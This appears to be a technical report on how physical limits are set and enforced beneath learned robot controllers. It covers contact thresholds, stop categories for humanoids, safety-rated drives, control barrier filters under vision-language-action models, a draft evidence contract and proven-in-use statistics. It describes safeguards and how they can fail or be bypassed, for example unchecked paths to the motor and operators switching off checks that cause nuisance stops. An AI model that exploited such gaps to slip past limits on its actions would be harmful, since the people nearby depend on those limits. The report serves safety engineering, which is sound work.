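The thresholds apply to what the machine is capable of, with no credit for software or safety functions that restrict it. This kind of limit is attractive for a robot under a learned controller because, if the motors are too weak to push harder than 50 newtons, the model cannot make the robot push harder, and there is no setting for anyone to change. The standard's requirements for safety functions are therefore lower in a Class I robot. They only need to reach PL b, which allows up to about one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Class II robots need PL d, and one route to it requires fewer than one dangerous failure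 in about 2.3 million hours.

Few useful robots qualify. The FR3, a research arm, can move its hand at 3.0 metres per second, twelve times the threshold, and slowing it down in software would not change its class. Its first four joints can each exert 87 newton-metres, enough to push with 87 newtons one metre from the joint and with more force closer in. Even the light Panda is too heavy. By the half-mass rule, its effective mass of 5.5 kilograms implies about 11 kilograms of moving parts without a gripper. If a robot's base moves, the base counts too, so the whole mass of a walking humanoid counts. Ferraro and colleagues therefore expect mobile robots to fall mostly into Class II.

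The force threshold also limits what a robot can lift. A force of 50 newtons can hold up about five kilograms. Digit 5, Agility Robotics' new humanoid, can carry about 50 pounds (23 kilograms), according to Claims Journal. Holding up that load takes about 220 newtons. Makers could build Class I robots for light bench work, but hardly for warehouse work or for helping someone out of a chair.

The thresholds also don't quite guarantee a painless contact. Ferraro and colleagues justify the 50 newtons by the Mainz results. Over half a square centimetre, the smallest contact area the standard allows for, 50 newtons produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the lowest pressure limit on the body, 110. But the 100 is an average over the contact area, whereas the Mainz figures are peak pressures, and the peak under a hard block is higher than the average. In the experiment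 by Lucas and colleagues, a block of almost exactly half a square centimetre began to cause pain above the elbow at about 20 newtons, well below 50.

Impacts are a separate problem, because Ferraro and colleagues read the 50 newtons as a limit on clamping, meaning a slow and sustained push. If a robot at the edge of Class I, with 10 kilograms of moving parts and therefore an effective mass of 5 kilograms, hits a face at 250 millimetres per second, the spring model gives a peak force of about 105 newtons, against a limit of 65. The impact would carry only about a sixth of a joule, so serious injury is unlikely, but the robot would exceed the contact limit while meeting every Class I threshold that applies to its weight and speed.

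Class I therefore works best for identifying robots so weak that their safety functions can be simpler. It uses the same three thresholds for every robot. Requiring all robots to stay within those thresholds would rule out most of the work that people want robots for.

### What a robot should do at its limit

Even if robots have to keep to different limits, they might still share a way of stopping. Machine builders use three categories of stop from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A Category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. A Category 1 stop brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power once it has come to rest. A Category 2 stop also brakes under power but leaves the power on afterwards, so the motors hold the machine in position.

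Losing power is a good outcome for an arm on a fixed base. The brakes in its joints clamp shut, the base holds the weight, and no command from any model can move the arm until someone restores power. A Category 1 stop is often gentler on the machine and its load, but it also ends with the power off. The exception is when the stopped arm traps a person, so DGUV asks for a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

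A standing humanoid has no such resting state. It can be modelled as a weight on top of a stiff leg, with the centre of mass 80 centimetres above the floor. If nothing corrects a small lean, it grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(height / gravitational acceleration), or 0.29 seconds. The robot stays up because its motors keep correcting the lean. If the power is cut, it topples, or its knees fold first. The 50-kilogram robot in the earlier example would release its 390 joules as it fell.

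Brakes that lock every joint do not help a robot that is walking, because the whole rigid figure keeps tipping forwards. In the same simple model, the robot can come to rest only if it puts a foot far enough ahead of its centre of mass:

distance = speed × √(height / gravitational acceleration)

At one metre per second this distance is 29 centimetres, and engineers call the point that far ahead the capture point. It is usually beyond the toes of the foot already on the ground, so the robot has to take at least one more step to stop. At a quarter of that speed the distance is seven centimetres, and the robot may be able to stop without another step. Stopping a walking robot is therefore a manoeuvre that needs power, working sensors and a free patch of floor.

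Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem in an earlier Digit, which took its safety commands from a controller outside the robot. When communication failed, the robot fell over, "creating new risks not previously accounted for". The company then put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled halt before losing power. The on-board controller provides safety functions at PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility Robotics still judged this insufficient to protect people nearby and kept the robots behind barriers.

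Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* goes further and argues that cutting power to a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Nathan Bivans, who wrote it, is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety systems for robots and works with Agility, so he has a stake in concluding that the old stops are too crude. He is right about the physics, but whether the fall is worse than the original hazard depends on where people are standing. If a humanoid is crushing someone against a wall, cutting the power may still be the best choice, because a limp robot at least stops pushing.

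His remedy is a graded response, in which the robot slows down, changes its route or pauses before an emergency stop becomes necessary. This would mean fewer falls, but the safety system would have to interpret far more of the robot's surroundings than it does for a simple stop, and each added judgement could be wrong.

Digit 5 is designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal reports that it uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if needed to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Koetsier (2026) writes in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that a manager can also halt the robot with a handheld pendant, and expects it to ship in 2027.

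Lowering its body brings a robot closer to a posture that it can hold without power, so that a Category 1 stop can end safely. It also leaves the robot less far to fall. If the same 50-kilogram robot tips over from a crouch and its centre of mass drops by 30 centimetres, it releases about 150 joules instead of 390. But crouching takes time and floor space, and folding legs can pinch. Kneeling is also unsafe if the robot is on a loading ramp or comes down on somebody's foot.

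The design also depends on detecting people in time. Agility Robotics calls its goal cooperative safety, meaning that the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance but without barriers. This is a limit on separation, and the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 apply only if the robot fails to keep that distance. The robot detects people using an onboard NVIDIA computing platform. Neither Agility Robotics nor Claims Journal reports how often the robot fails to detect someone or how long it takes to sit down. Both figures are needed to work out how far away a person must be for the response to work. For example, a robot moving at one metre per second that takes half a second to react and another second to sit down could travel more than half a metre before it is down.

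Even among humanoids, the right response depends on what has gone wrong. The safe state that Siemens chose for its Unitree G1, standing still and balanced, is close to a Category 2 stop. It avoids a fall and needs little extra floor space, but it depends on the balancing software throughout. Sitting down depends on that software for a second or two and on very little afterwards, so it may be better when the fault is in the robot itself. When the robot is working properly and somebody has only walked past, standing still wastes less time.

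### A number, a method or a rule

The strongest candidate for a universal limit is the load that a human body can take. A chest is equally fragile whether a welding arm or a humanoid runs into it, so a table of forces and pressures can apply to any machine. The present table needs repair because its force values are provisional, its standard test block may make results look better than they are, and it covers only adults at work. Further experiments can correct most of these faults in the data. The three Class I thresholds are universal only in that every maker can use them to find out which requirements apply.

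Speed limits are better shared as a method of calculation than as a single speed. With the common limits for the body, the formula *v* = *F* / √(μ*k*) gives 0.49 metres per second for one robot and 0.35 metres per second for another, and both speeds protect the chest equally. Two makers who use the formula will get comparable limits only if they also agree on how to estimate the effective mass, which body part to assume and whether the person might be trapped, so a standard would achieve more by fixing those assumptions than by fixing a speed. The choice between the two treatments of a trapped hand changes the calculated limit sixfold, far more than most differences between robots do.

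A common speed cap could cause accidents. Suppose a regulator limited every moving part of every robot to 250 millimetres per second, and somebody bumped into a humanoid hard enough to set it moving at one metre per second. To stay upright, the robot would have to place a foot 29 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass within a few tenths of a second. At 250 millimetres per second, the foot would take more than a second to get there, and the robot would have fallen by then. A leg therefore needs a higher limit than a hand, and perhaps a higher one during a stumble than during ordinary walking. ISO 25785-1, a standard now in preparation for industrial robots that have to balance, will have to deal with such cases.

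A shared requirement for how robots respond at a limit has to be a rule rather than a number or formula, because the right response depends on the machine. Cutting the power, for example, is right for a bolted-down arm but wrong for a walking humanoid. One possible rule is "no command outside the declared envelope reaches the motor", where the envelope is the range of positions, speeds and torques that the maker has declared for that machine. This rule applies to both a tabletop arm and a humanoid, and a laboratory can check each against its own declared limits.

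The rule does not by itself make a robot safe, because a maker could declare a very wide envelope and stay within it. The maker therefore needs to justify the envelope, and for contact with people it can use the common body limits to do so. The rule also does not specify what the motor should receive in place of a blocked command. A fixed arm can receive nothing, but a humanoid immediately needs another command from software that can keep it upright. In a robot like Figure's Helix 02, the neural network that issues the actuator commands also controls the whole body, so blocking its output to prevent a dangerous motion may also make the robot lose its balance.

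## How can a limit be enforced beneath a learned controller?

Hardware or software between the model and the joint has to enforce the rule that no command outside the declared envelope reaches the motor. A check close to the model can use more information about the scene, while one close to the motor depends on fewer parts, so less can go wrong with it. Most robots have several checks, one beneath another.

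### Six places for a limit

The times in this table are typical values, and products vary.

| Place | Information available | Time to act | What could disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Camera images, the request, joint angles | 50–300 ms | A scene unlike the training data |
| Planning software | The intended path and a map of the surroundings | Under 1 ms to 100 ms | A wrong map, or a crash of the computer it shares with the model |
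| Control framework, such as ROS 2 | Commands to every joint, and measured positions | 1–10 ms | A setting left off, or a software fault |
| Separate safety controller | Its own readings from every joint, plus door switches and scanners | 5–50 ms | Wrong settings, or somebody wiring round it |
| Safety-rated motor drive | Position, speed and current of one motor | 1–10 ms | Wrong settings, or two faults at once |
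| Mechanical stop | None | On contact | A broken or loose stop |

Training is worthwhile because it can make a model less likely to break a limit, but it does not ensure that the limit always holds. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on demonstrations of a person steering a robot arm over and around obstacles. Without a filter beneath it, the model avoided collisions in 65% of runs with familiar kinds of obstacle and 35% with unfamiliar ones. When trained instead on demonstrations that took varied routes with no obstacles present, it avoided collisions in 80% and 50% of runs. Adding a filter beneath the model raised all four figures to 100%.

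Planning software has the whole intended path, so it can reject a movement before it starts. But the higher a program sits above the motors, the less its instructions guarantee about motion. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes software that chooses which of a robot's skills to run next, used on a four-legged robot in a warehouse. When this software cancels a skill, it treats the robot as free for another job as soon as the skill's own software replies. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumes the reply comes only once the robot has stopped. Otherwise the robot may still be moving when the next job begins.

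In ROS 2, the limiters are in ros2_control. The basic one clamps each joint's position, velocity and acceleration to their allowed ranges, according to ros2_control's *joint_limits Namespace Reference*. In the Jazzy release, the switch that enforces command limits across the whole robot is off by default. Even with limiters running, some limits may be missing. ros2_control prints a list of active limits at start-up, and the example in its documentation shows a joint with limits on position, speed and effort but none on acceleration or jerk. The documentation's sections on how to configure the limits and how the limiters work contain only "tba".

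The code is also new. According to the ros2_control change log, developers integrated limit enforcement in April 2025, corrected its handling of position and speed limits a week later, and in July fixed limiters that crashed when a joint accepted more than one kind of command. Quick repairs are a strength of open-source software, but a robot maker who relies on these limiters has to test them again after every update.

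A separate safety controller has its own processor, so it keeps running when the model's computer crashes. It can also combine the readings from all the joints to calculate how fast the hand is moving. KEBA, an Austrian automation company that sells such equipment, lists this calculation among its specialities in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024). The calculation depends on accurate settings. If an arm swings at one radian per second and its hand is 0.8 metres from the joint, the hand moves at 0.8 metres per second. If a tool extends the arm by 0.3 metres but isn't entered in the settings, the tip moves at 1.1 metres per second while the controller still calculates 0.8.

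A mechanical stop is a block of metal that a joint runs into. It needs no power, sensor or software, but it limits only position, and the joint may hit it at full speed. ISO's industrial robot standard has separate clauses for mechanical limiting, electro-mechanical limiting (such as a switch that cuts the power), software-based limiting, and dynamic limiting, in which the permitted space changes as the robot works.

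### What a safety-rated drive does

A motor drive turns a motor by switching power transistors on and off in a pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field. IEC 61800-5-2, the international standard for safety functions in drives, defines what a drive can do when something goes wrong.

The most basic function is safe torque off (STO). The drive blocks the switching signals to its transistors, and without them the motor cannot produce sustained torque, even though the drive is still connected to its supply. STO does not apply a brake, so a raised arm will drop unless separate brakes hold it. STO also cannot prevent a rare fault in which two transistors short-circuit together, which can make a permanent-magnet motor jerk by up to half a turn divided by its number of pole pairs. For a motor with ten pole pairs behind a 100:1 gearbox, that is 18 degrees at the motor and 0.18 degrees at the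 joint, or about 2.5 millimetres at a hand 80 centimetres away.

Safely limited speed (SLS) compares the motor's speed with a limit. In most drives, the ordinary controller is responsible for staying below the limit, and the safety function stops the motor if the controller fails, so the speed can briefly exceed the limit. If a joint is accelerating at 10 rad/s² and the drive takes 10 milliseconds to detect the violation, the joint gains another 0.1 rad/s before the stop begins. A maker who wants the joint never to exceed 2.0 rad/s therefore has to set the SLS limit at 1.9 rad/s or lower.

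Safely limited position (SLP) does the same for the motor's angle. It has a similar problem, because a drive that reacts only when the joint reaches its limit will stop the joint past that limit. The standard also defines functions that limit torque and acceleration.

A drive measures only its own motor, so it cannot enforce a limit on the hand. Suppose an arm is outstretched, with the shoulder 0.8 metres from the hand and the elbow 0.4 metres from it, and each joint is limited to one radian per second. If both joints turn at that speed in the same direction, neither joint exceeds its limit, but the hand moves at 1.2 metres per second. A shared limit on hand speed therefore needs a safety controller above the drives.

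### How reliable the safety function has to be

Safety functions usually have two channels. Two sensors measure the joint's angle, two processors compare it with the limit, and either processor can trigger STO by its own route. The processors also compare results and stop the motor if they disagree. The protection therefore still works if one sensor sticks or one chip fails. This design roughly matches Category 3 in ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels. Under Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, and where practicable the system must detect the fault by the next time the function has to act.

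Two channels can still fail together, for example if the cabinet overheats or both processors run the same faulty program. Makers may therefore use different chips or software in each. A second copy of a VLA would not provide a second channel of this kind because, given the same images, it would probably make the same mistake.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 offers three ways to meet the requirement for ordinary, Class II robots, which KEBA lists as follows:

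- PL d with Category 3;
- SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, meaning that the function survives one fault, assessed over 20 years;
- SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

KEBA published its list a year before the standard came out, but the failure rate in it matches the one Ferraro and colleagues give for the published edition. PL d and SIL 2 both permit up to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so the third option allows less than half that rate and, in exchange, drops the fixed requirement to tolerate a fault. Two KEBA engineers ask whether this will lead to single-channel safety systems in robotics. These could save space and money in a humanoid with dozens of joints, but a single failure could remove the protection.

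At a rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year could have up to nine dangerous failures a year in each such safety function. A dangerous failure leaves the robot without that protection, but harm follows only if a command then breaks the limit before anybody finds the fault. A welding robot that repeats a tested path seldom receives such a command. A learned controller may issue them more often, in which case the same failure rate gives people less protection.

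The rating also does not cover whether the limit is correct. If someone enters 3.0 metres per second instead of 0.3, a PL d safety function will reliably enforce the wrong limit.

### A joint close to its limit

Suppose a joint has 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) left before its position limit and can brake at 10 rad/s². Its braking distance, speed² / (2 × braking rate), must not exceed the distance left, which gives the highest safe speed:

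speed = √(2 × 10 × 0.2) = 2.0 rad/s

If the brakes take 20 milliseconds to act, the joint first travels at full speed for that time, so the condition becomes

speed × 0.02 + speed² / 20 = 0.2

and the highest safe speed falls to about 1.8 rad/s. The effect of the delay is proportionally larger closer to the limit.

| Distance left (rad) | Safe speed with no delay (rad/s) | Safe speed with a 20 ms delay (rad/s) |
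|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Suppose the only protection is a clamp on speed, set at 2.62 rad/s, the speed cap for the first joint of Franka Robotics' FR3. The model outputs a command of 2.62 rad/s when the joint is 0.2 radians from its position limit, and the clamp allows it because the speed is within the cap. But the joint needs 0.34 radians to stop from that speed. Even if braking starts at once, the joint reaches its position limit at about 1.7 rad/s and either overruns it by 8 degrees or hits a mechanical stop. Clamping the position command as well does not help, because a moving joint cannot stop the moment its target does.

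A speed limit keeps a joint within its position limit only if the allowed speed falls as the joint approaches that position. The FR3 arm's own speed limits fall in this way, so programmers who assume a fixed cap can exceed them unexpectedly. Fraunhofer's *Joint velocity violation when at joint limits*, a software bug report, describes an operator steering an FR3 arm by remote control. The software had already scaled the commands to fixed acceleration and jerk limits, but the arm still aborted the motion for a speed violation near the end of a joint's range.

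A fixed speed cap can work if the joint stays well away from the ends of its range. Franka Robotics suggests a set of simplified limits for this purpose. They reduce the travel of the FR3's first joint by about 32 degrees at each end and its top speed by nearly a quarter.

Software checks a joint at intervals, so a command that is safe now must also leave enough room to stop at the next check. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) therefore applies the braking formula to the position and speed that the joint will have one time step later. "Viability" means that the joint can still stop in time. To also keep an arm from hitting itself, the paper simulates braking from many starting states and trains a neural network on the results. The protection then includes a learned component, so someone has to show that the network's predictions are reliable.

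All these calculations assume a braking rate. PlaCo's *Joint, velocity and torque limits*, the documentation for a robot motion library, tells users to choose a rate the robot can always achieve. If they don't choose one, the library uses 1 rad/s², which permits only 0.63 rad/s at 0.2 radians from the limit. Overestimating the rate is more dangerous. If a heavy load reduces the real braking rate from 10 to 8 rad/s², the safe speed drops to 1.8 rad/s, the same as with the 20-millisecond delay.

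A motor's supply voltage also restricts the acceleration it can produce. *VRA* (2026) builds this restriction into its joint limits. In its hardware tests, a learned controller with no information about the joint limits ran a four-legged robot while a layer beneath the controller enforced them. With VRA, the robot stood on its hind legs and moved its upper limbs smoothly enough to finish its task, which it did not do with an earlier method of enforcing the same limits.

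### Clamping, correcting and switching

Clamping is the simplest response to a command that breaks a limit. It needs almost no computation, and an engineer can predict the result for any one joint. An older ROS guide, *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, describes a version that truncates excessive effort and applies a damping force to a joint that exceeds its speed limit. But clamping joints separately can change the path of the robot's hand. If a straight movement needs one joint to turn at 2 rad/s and another at 1 rad/s, and a clamp holds the first to 1 rad/s, the hand leaves the straight line and may hit something it would otherwise have missed.

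A control barrier function treats the command as a whole. Engineers define a safety margin *h*, such as the distance between the gripper and an obstacle, which must never fall below zero. At each step the filter looks for the command *u* closest to the model's command that meets one condition:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*(model)‖² subject to (rate of change of *h*) ≥ −α*h*

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Far from an obstacle, the filter passes the model's command unchanged. Near an obstacle, the robot may approach only slowly, but it can still move sideways or away. A clamp or a stop might halt a robot beside a wall, whereas this filter lets it move along the wall.

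The guarantee depends on the motors being able to follow the corrected command. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets α to 10 per second for the movement of a robot's hand. For the joint in the example, that value would permit a speed of 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 rad/s. To keep meeting the condition, the joint would then have to slow down at 10 × 2.0 = 20 rad/s², twice what its brakes can manage. Braking as hard as it can, it would stop exactly at its position limit, and any delay would make it overrun. With α at 5, it could move at only 1.0 rad/s and would need to brake at 5 rad/s², which it can do. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that its filter's guarantee holds only if the arm tracks the commanded speeds closely enough.

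The remaining option is to switch to a trusted fallback, known in aviation as run-time assurance. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) turns each chunk of the model's actions into a planned path. Before every small step along the path, the software checks that the robot could take the step and then brake to a stop without breaking a limit, wherever a nearby person could have moved in that time. The robot takes the step if it passes, and otherwise carries out the last stop that passed, slowing down along the path it was already on. The arm always has a checked way to stop, provided the measurements of the person are accurate enough and the person moves no faster than assumed.

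ROS 2 lets engineers list fallback controllers to take over when another controller fails. ros2_control's *Controller Manager* warns that these fallbacks can start only if their connections to the joints are available at that moment, and recommends testing the switch in simulation first.

In *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (Electronic Design, 2025), Andrew Singletary argues against relying on stops. He writes that abrupt halts can damage equipment and hold up production, and that when an independent safety system cuts in, developers get little idea of what went wrong. He prefers control barrier functions, which his company, 3Laws, sells. His complaint about halts is fair, but stopping is simpler for the safety system, which only has to detect that something is wrong. To correct a movement, as control barrier functions do, it must also find a safe one.

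### Safety filters under vision-language-action models

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 put such filters under VLAs. The results in this table come from the original models, without extra training to adapt them to the filter.

| Experiment | Setting | Runs with a violation, without / with filter | Task success, without / with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, π0.5, sponge | Real arm | 100% / 0% | 30% / 5% |
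| Huang and colleagues, π0.5, drawer | Real arm | 100% / 0% | 45% / 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, GR00T N1.5, sponge | Real arm | 100% / 0% | 35% / 40% |
| Huang and colleagues, GR00T N1.5, drawer | Real arm | 100% / 0% | 70% / 40% |
| Römer and colleagues, SmolVLA, handover | Real arm | 100% / 0% | 77% / 80% |
| Hu and colleagues, π0.5 | Simulation | 83% / 31% | 58% / 68% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, π0.5 | Simulation | 77% / 9% | 49% / 56% |

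Huang and colleagues tested a Franka Panda arm on two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. Their filter located the obstacle with a depth camera, modelled it and the gripper as ellipsoids, and used a control barrier function to keep the two apart. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter, but had no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar kinds of obstacle. Some of those 240 runs used models with extra training.

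Task success fell severely for π0.5 because the filter pushed the arm into positions missing from the model's training data, where its commands became unreliable. But every success without the filter involved a collision, so the filter raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 0% to 5%. Huang and colleagues then trained the models on more varied routes, using the same number of demonstrations, and success with the filter rose to between 65% and 90%. Part of the loss in task success therefore comes from too little variety in training, which makers can correct.

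Römer and colleagues avoided most of that drawback by braking along the planned path. In their only test with a VLA, a small model called SmolVLA directed a Franka FR3 arm to take blocks from a person's moving hand. They limited the robot's kinetic energy on contact to 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a trapped one. To meet these limits, an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms would have to stay below about 0.3 and 0.07 metres per second, respectively. Without the filter, the robot broke the limit in every run and during 41% of the time steps. With the filter, the robot never broke it in 30 runs, and task success hardly changed.

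Römer and colleagues also compared the two kinds of filter on a sorting task, using a smaller learned controller that takes no spoken or written request. The robot put red blocks in a box while a person reached in for green ones. It succeeded in 80% of runs with path braking and 43% with a control barrier function, which often pushed the arm into positions unfamiliar to the controller. The task favors path braking, because a person's hand soon moves away. An arm that can only slow down along its path would wait indefinitely for a fixed obstacle. Huang and colleagues make this objection, and Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work.

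The two simulation studies used SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues built by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 existing robot tasks. Each study ran 1,600 trials per method, but they counted collisions differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. The filter that Hu and colleagues tested took 0.356 milliseconds per step. The robot still collided in 31% of runs, mainly because the software misidentified the obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also covered only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit obstacles.

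Wilkinson and colleagues applied their filter to the whole arm and whatever it was holding. They reran the earlier filter under their own rules and found collisions in 27% of runs, compared with 9% for their filter. When their filter left out the held object, its collision rate rose to 23%. The filter improved overall task success because fewer collisions spoiled the task, but success fell from 50% to 39% on the tasks that varied the target object. The model sometimes kept reaching for something that the filter blocked it from touching. They also demonstrated the system on a real FR3, picking up a banana in clutter while a person and a ball got in the way, but did not report failure rates.

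Slow map updates were also an obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues needed 262 milliseconds to update a map of the whole workspace in one-centimetre cells, and an arm moving at one metre per second would travel 26 centimetres in that time. They cut the update to 8.5 milliseconds by using three-centimetre cells for most of the space and one-centimetre cells only around the task.

These filters are research software, and they all depend on measurements of objects or people outside the robot. A safety-rated drive doesn't need those measurements, so a maker can put one beneath the filter to enforce a simpler limit. Suppose the filter keeps a joint below 1.6 rad/s when somebody is near, and the drive trips at 1.8 rad/s. In normal work the drive never intervenes, so it causes no nuisance stops (protective stops when there was no danger). If the filter fails to detect the person, the drive still stops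 the joint soon after it passes 1.8 rad/s. Two makers with different models and filters could use the same drive function and test it in the same way, which would be much harder with filters that depend on each maker's cameras and maps.

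## What evidence would show that a limit holds?

A maker can fit a safety-rated drive, set a speed limit and claim that no joint will exceed it. Outsiders cannot verify the claim without testing the robot or studying the records of someone else's tests. In 2026 Keith Gariepy, founder of Invariant Governor Systems, published the Sentinel Safety Contract (SSC), a draft scheme for producing such records in a form that anyone could check and rerun. The SSC is one developer's self-funded, uncertified proposal, but it is specific about what the evidence should contain.

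### A draft contract for the actuator boundary

Gariepy describes the scheme in *Sentinel*, a page on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The contract is a machine-readable file that caps each actuator's speed and acceleration, defines modes for teaching, field use and maintenance, and specifies how the robot stops. A conformance harness then sends excessive, malformed and random commands and records what happens. Each run produces an evidence pack with the configuration, an identifier for the exact firmware build, the number of trials and the outcome of each enforcement. The pack also includes the number of times the checking device hung ("wedges") and the device's response delay at the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles.

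The checking device is a small microcontroller board between the controller and the actuator. In field use, it reduces any command above the cap to the cap and logs the change. When it has to stop the robot, it holds the joint in place with limited effort and stays in that state. In Gariepy's bench demonstration, a joint may move between 10 and 170 degrees, and the board replaces any request outside that range with the configured limit.

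The log from this demonstration shows that the board changed the command, but not that the joint stayed below 170 degrees, because a fast joint can overrun its target while braking. Only a separate measurement can confirm the joint's position. Gariepy postpones that measurement, which would use an encoder (an angle sensor) outside the robot, to a later stage of the project.

The caps are also hard to share as numbers because SSC states them in actuator ticks per second, where a tick is the smallest step the actuator registers. A cap of 1,000 ticks per second is about 1.5 rad/s on an actuator with 4,096 ticks per turn and about 0.4 rad/s on one with 16,384. Two makers could use the same file format and tests, but each would have to work out its own caps.

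Gariepy himself asks in *Proposal*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, whether he is "solving the wrong problem", and whether the check belongs in the driver, in a wrapper around the controllers or outside ROS. On the crowdfunding page, he says the two main risks are that malformed traffic could lock up the board and that nuisance stops could tempt people to bypass it. He trims commands by default instead of refusing them because of the second risk. Posting as keith_igs on the Effective Altruism Forum, he has also asked whether anyone knows of good frameworks for making such claims reproducible.

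The forum post drew one reply, which asks for four things:

- tests of every path to the motor, because most of the replier's real failures are "a second door, not a weak door";
- a stated and tested answer for each component on whether it fails open (commands pass unchecked) or fails closed (commands stop);
- tests under load, since a limit that holds at 10 commands a second may not hold at 200;
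- the violation rate with no stress applied, so that readers can separate the effect of the test from ordinary behaviour.

The request for a baseline matters most for nuisance stops. When Julio presented a similar check on the same forum in *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, another developer replied that their own safety check fires in about 4% of harmless episodes. At that rate, a robot that hands over 500 parts a day would stop for no reason about 20 times a day, and its operators would soon look for a way to switch the check off.

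As of December 2026, there is no public sign of an SSC version after 1.1 or of a laboratory outside the project using SSC. Other systems already contain parts of the idea. *DynaHarness* (2026) routes every robot command through one set of checks and logs refused commands even when the robot never moves. SINT, one of the systems that *ADF-EA* (2026) compares, keeps a ledger of cryptographically linked entries.

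### What a clean log can hide

Gariepy plans the same kind of link for his evidence packs. Each log entry would carry a short code computed from the entry before it, so anyone who altered one entry would have to recompute the codes in all the later ones. This would make tampering easier to detect, but an entry may have been wrong when the device wrote it, and the maker may have thrown away runs that went badly. Joy (2026) addresses the problem of discarded runs in *Alpha*, a system for injecting faults into a simulated robot arm, by accounting for 169 pilot attempts as well as the 150 final ones.

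Percentiles can hide violations too. At 1,000 commands a second, about ten every second take longer than the 99th-percentile delay, and one late check can break an invariant. An evidence pack therefore also needs to include the longest delay.

Laboratories also have to agree on what counts as one violation. Joy's simulator checks for contact 240 times a second, so a single contact lasting half a second can produce more than 100 records. Joy merges them into one incident, which ends only after 15 consecutive checks without a violation. A laboratory that required a longer gap between incidents would report fewer of them for the same arm.

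A log with no violations may come from a check that has stopped working. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), which specifies an independent monitor for robots, points out that a monitor can take its reference measurement while the robot is starting up. The resulting faulty reference may disable a check, and the log will still look compliant. A harness can catch this by commanding a known violation at the start of each session and confirming that it appears in the log.

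### How far failure-free hours go

Long experience without a failure sounds like the most direct evidence of reliability. How much it proves follows from a short calculation. If a safety function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

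At any higher rate, so clean a record would turn up less than one time in twenty. The table applies this to several targets.

| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots working 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of PL b) | 300,000 | 1.5 years |
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of PL d) | 3 million | 15 years |
| 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ (one ISO 10218-1 option) | 6.8 million | 34 years |
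| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic failures in large airliners) | 3 billion | 15,000 years |

IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, explains that the 2025 standards assign a level to each safety function separately, so the figure of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ does not apply to every function.

Agility Robotics reports more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation for its robots, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). If no dangerous failures occurred in those hours, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate would be about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly 100 times the 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ target and too high even for PL b. One dangerous failure would raise the bound to 7.3 × 10⁻⁵.

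Even that bound assumes that all the hours are comparable. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which uses the same formula for space habitats, warns that the formula does not hold for hours pooled from different designs. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, require typical conditions of use, observable failures, and a record of all operating time and all failures. Agility's deployed robots have worked in cells that separate them from people, so their hours are little evidence of how well Digit 5 will detect somebody walking past. A failed safety function can also go unnoticed for months if no situation requires it, and the hours after the failure would still count as failure-free.

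Schäbe and Braband use the Therac-25 to illustrate the problem. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had run flawlessly for a total of about 50,000 hours by the day before the first incident. That estimate seems to count every treatment as an hour, which would make it too high, but it is still far short of the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1, the lowest integrity level. The program had contained two faults from the start. One appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, which took practice. The other occasionally returned a counter to zero, which made the software skip its safety checks.

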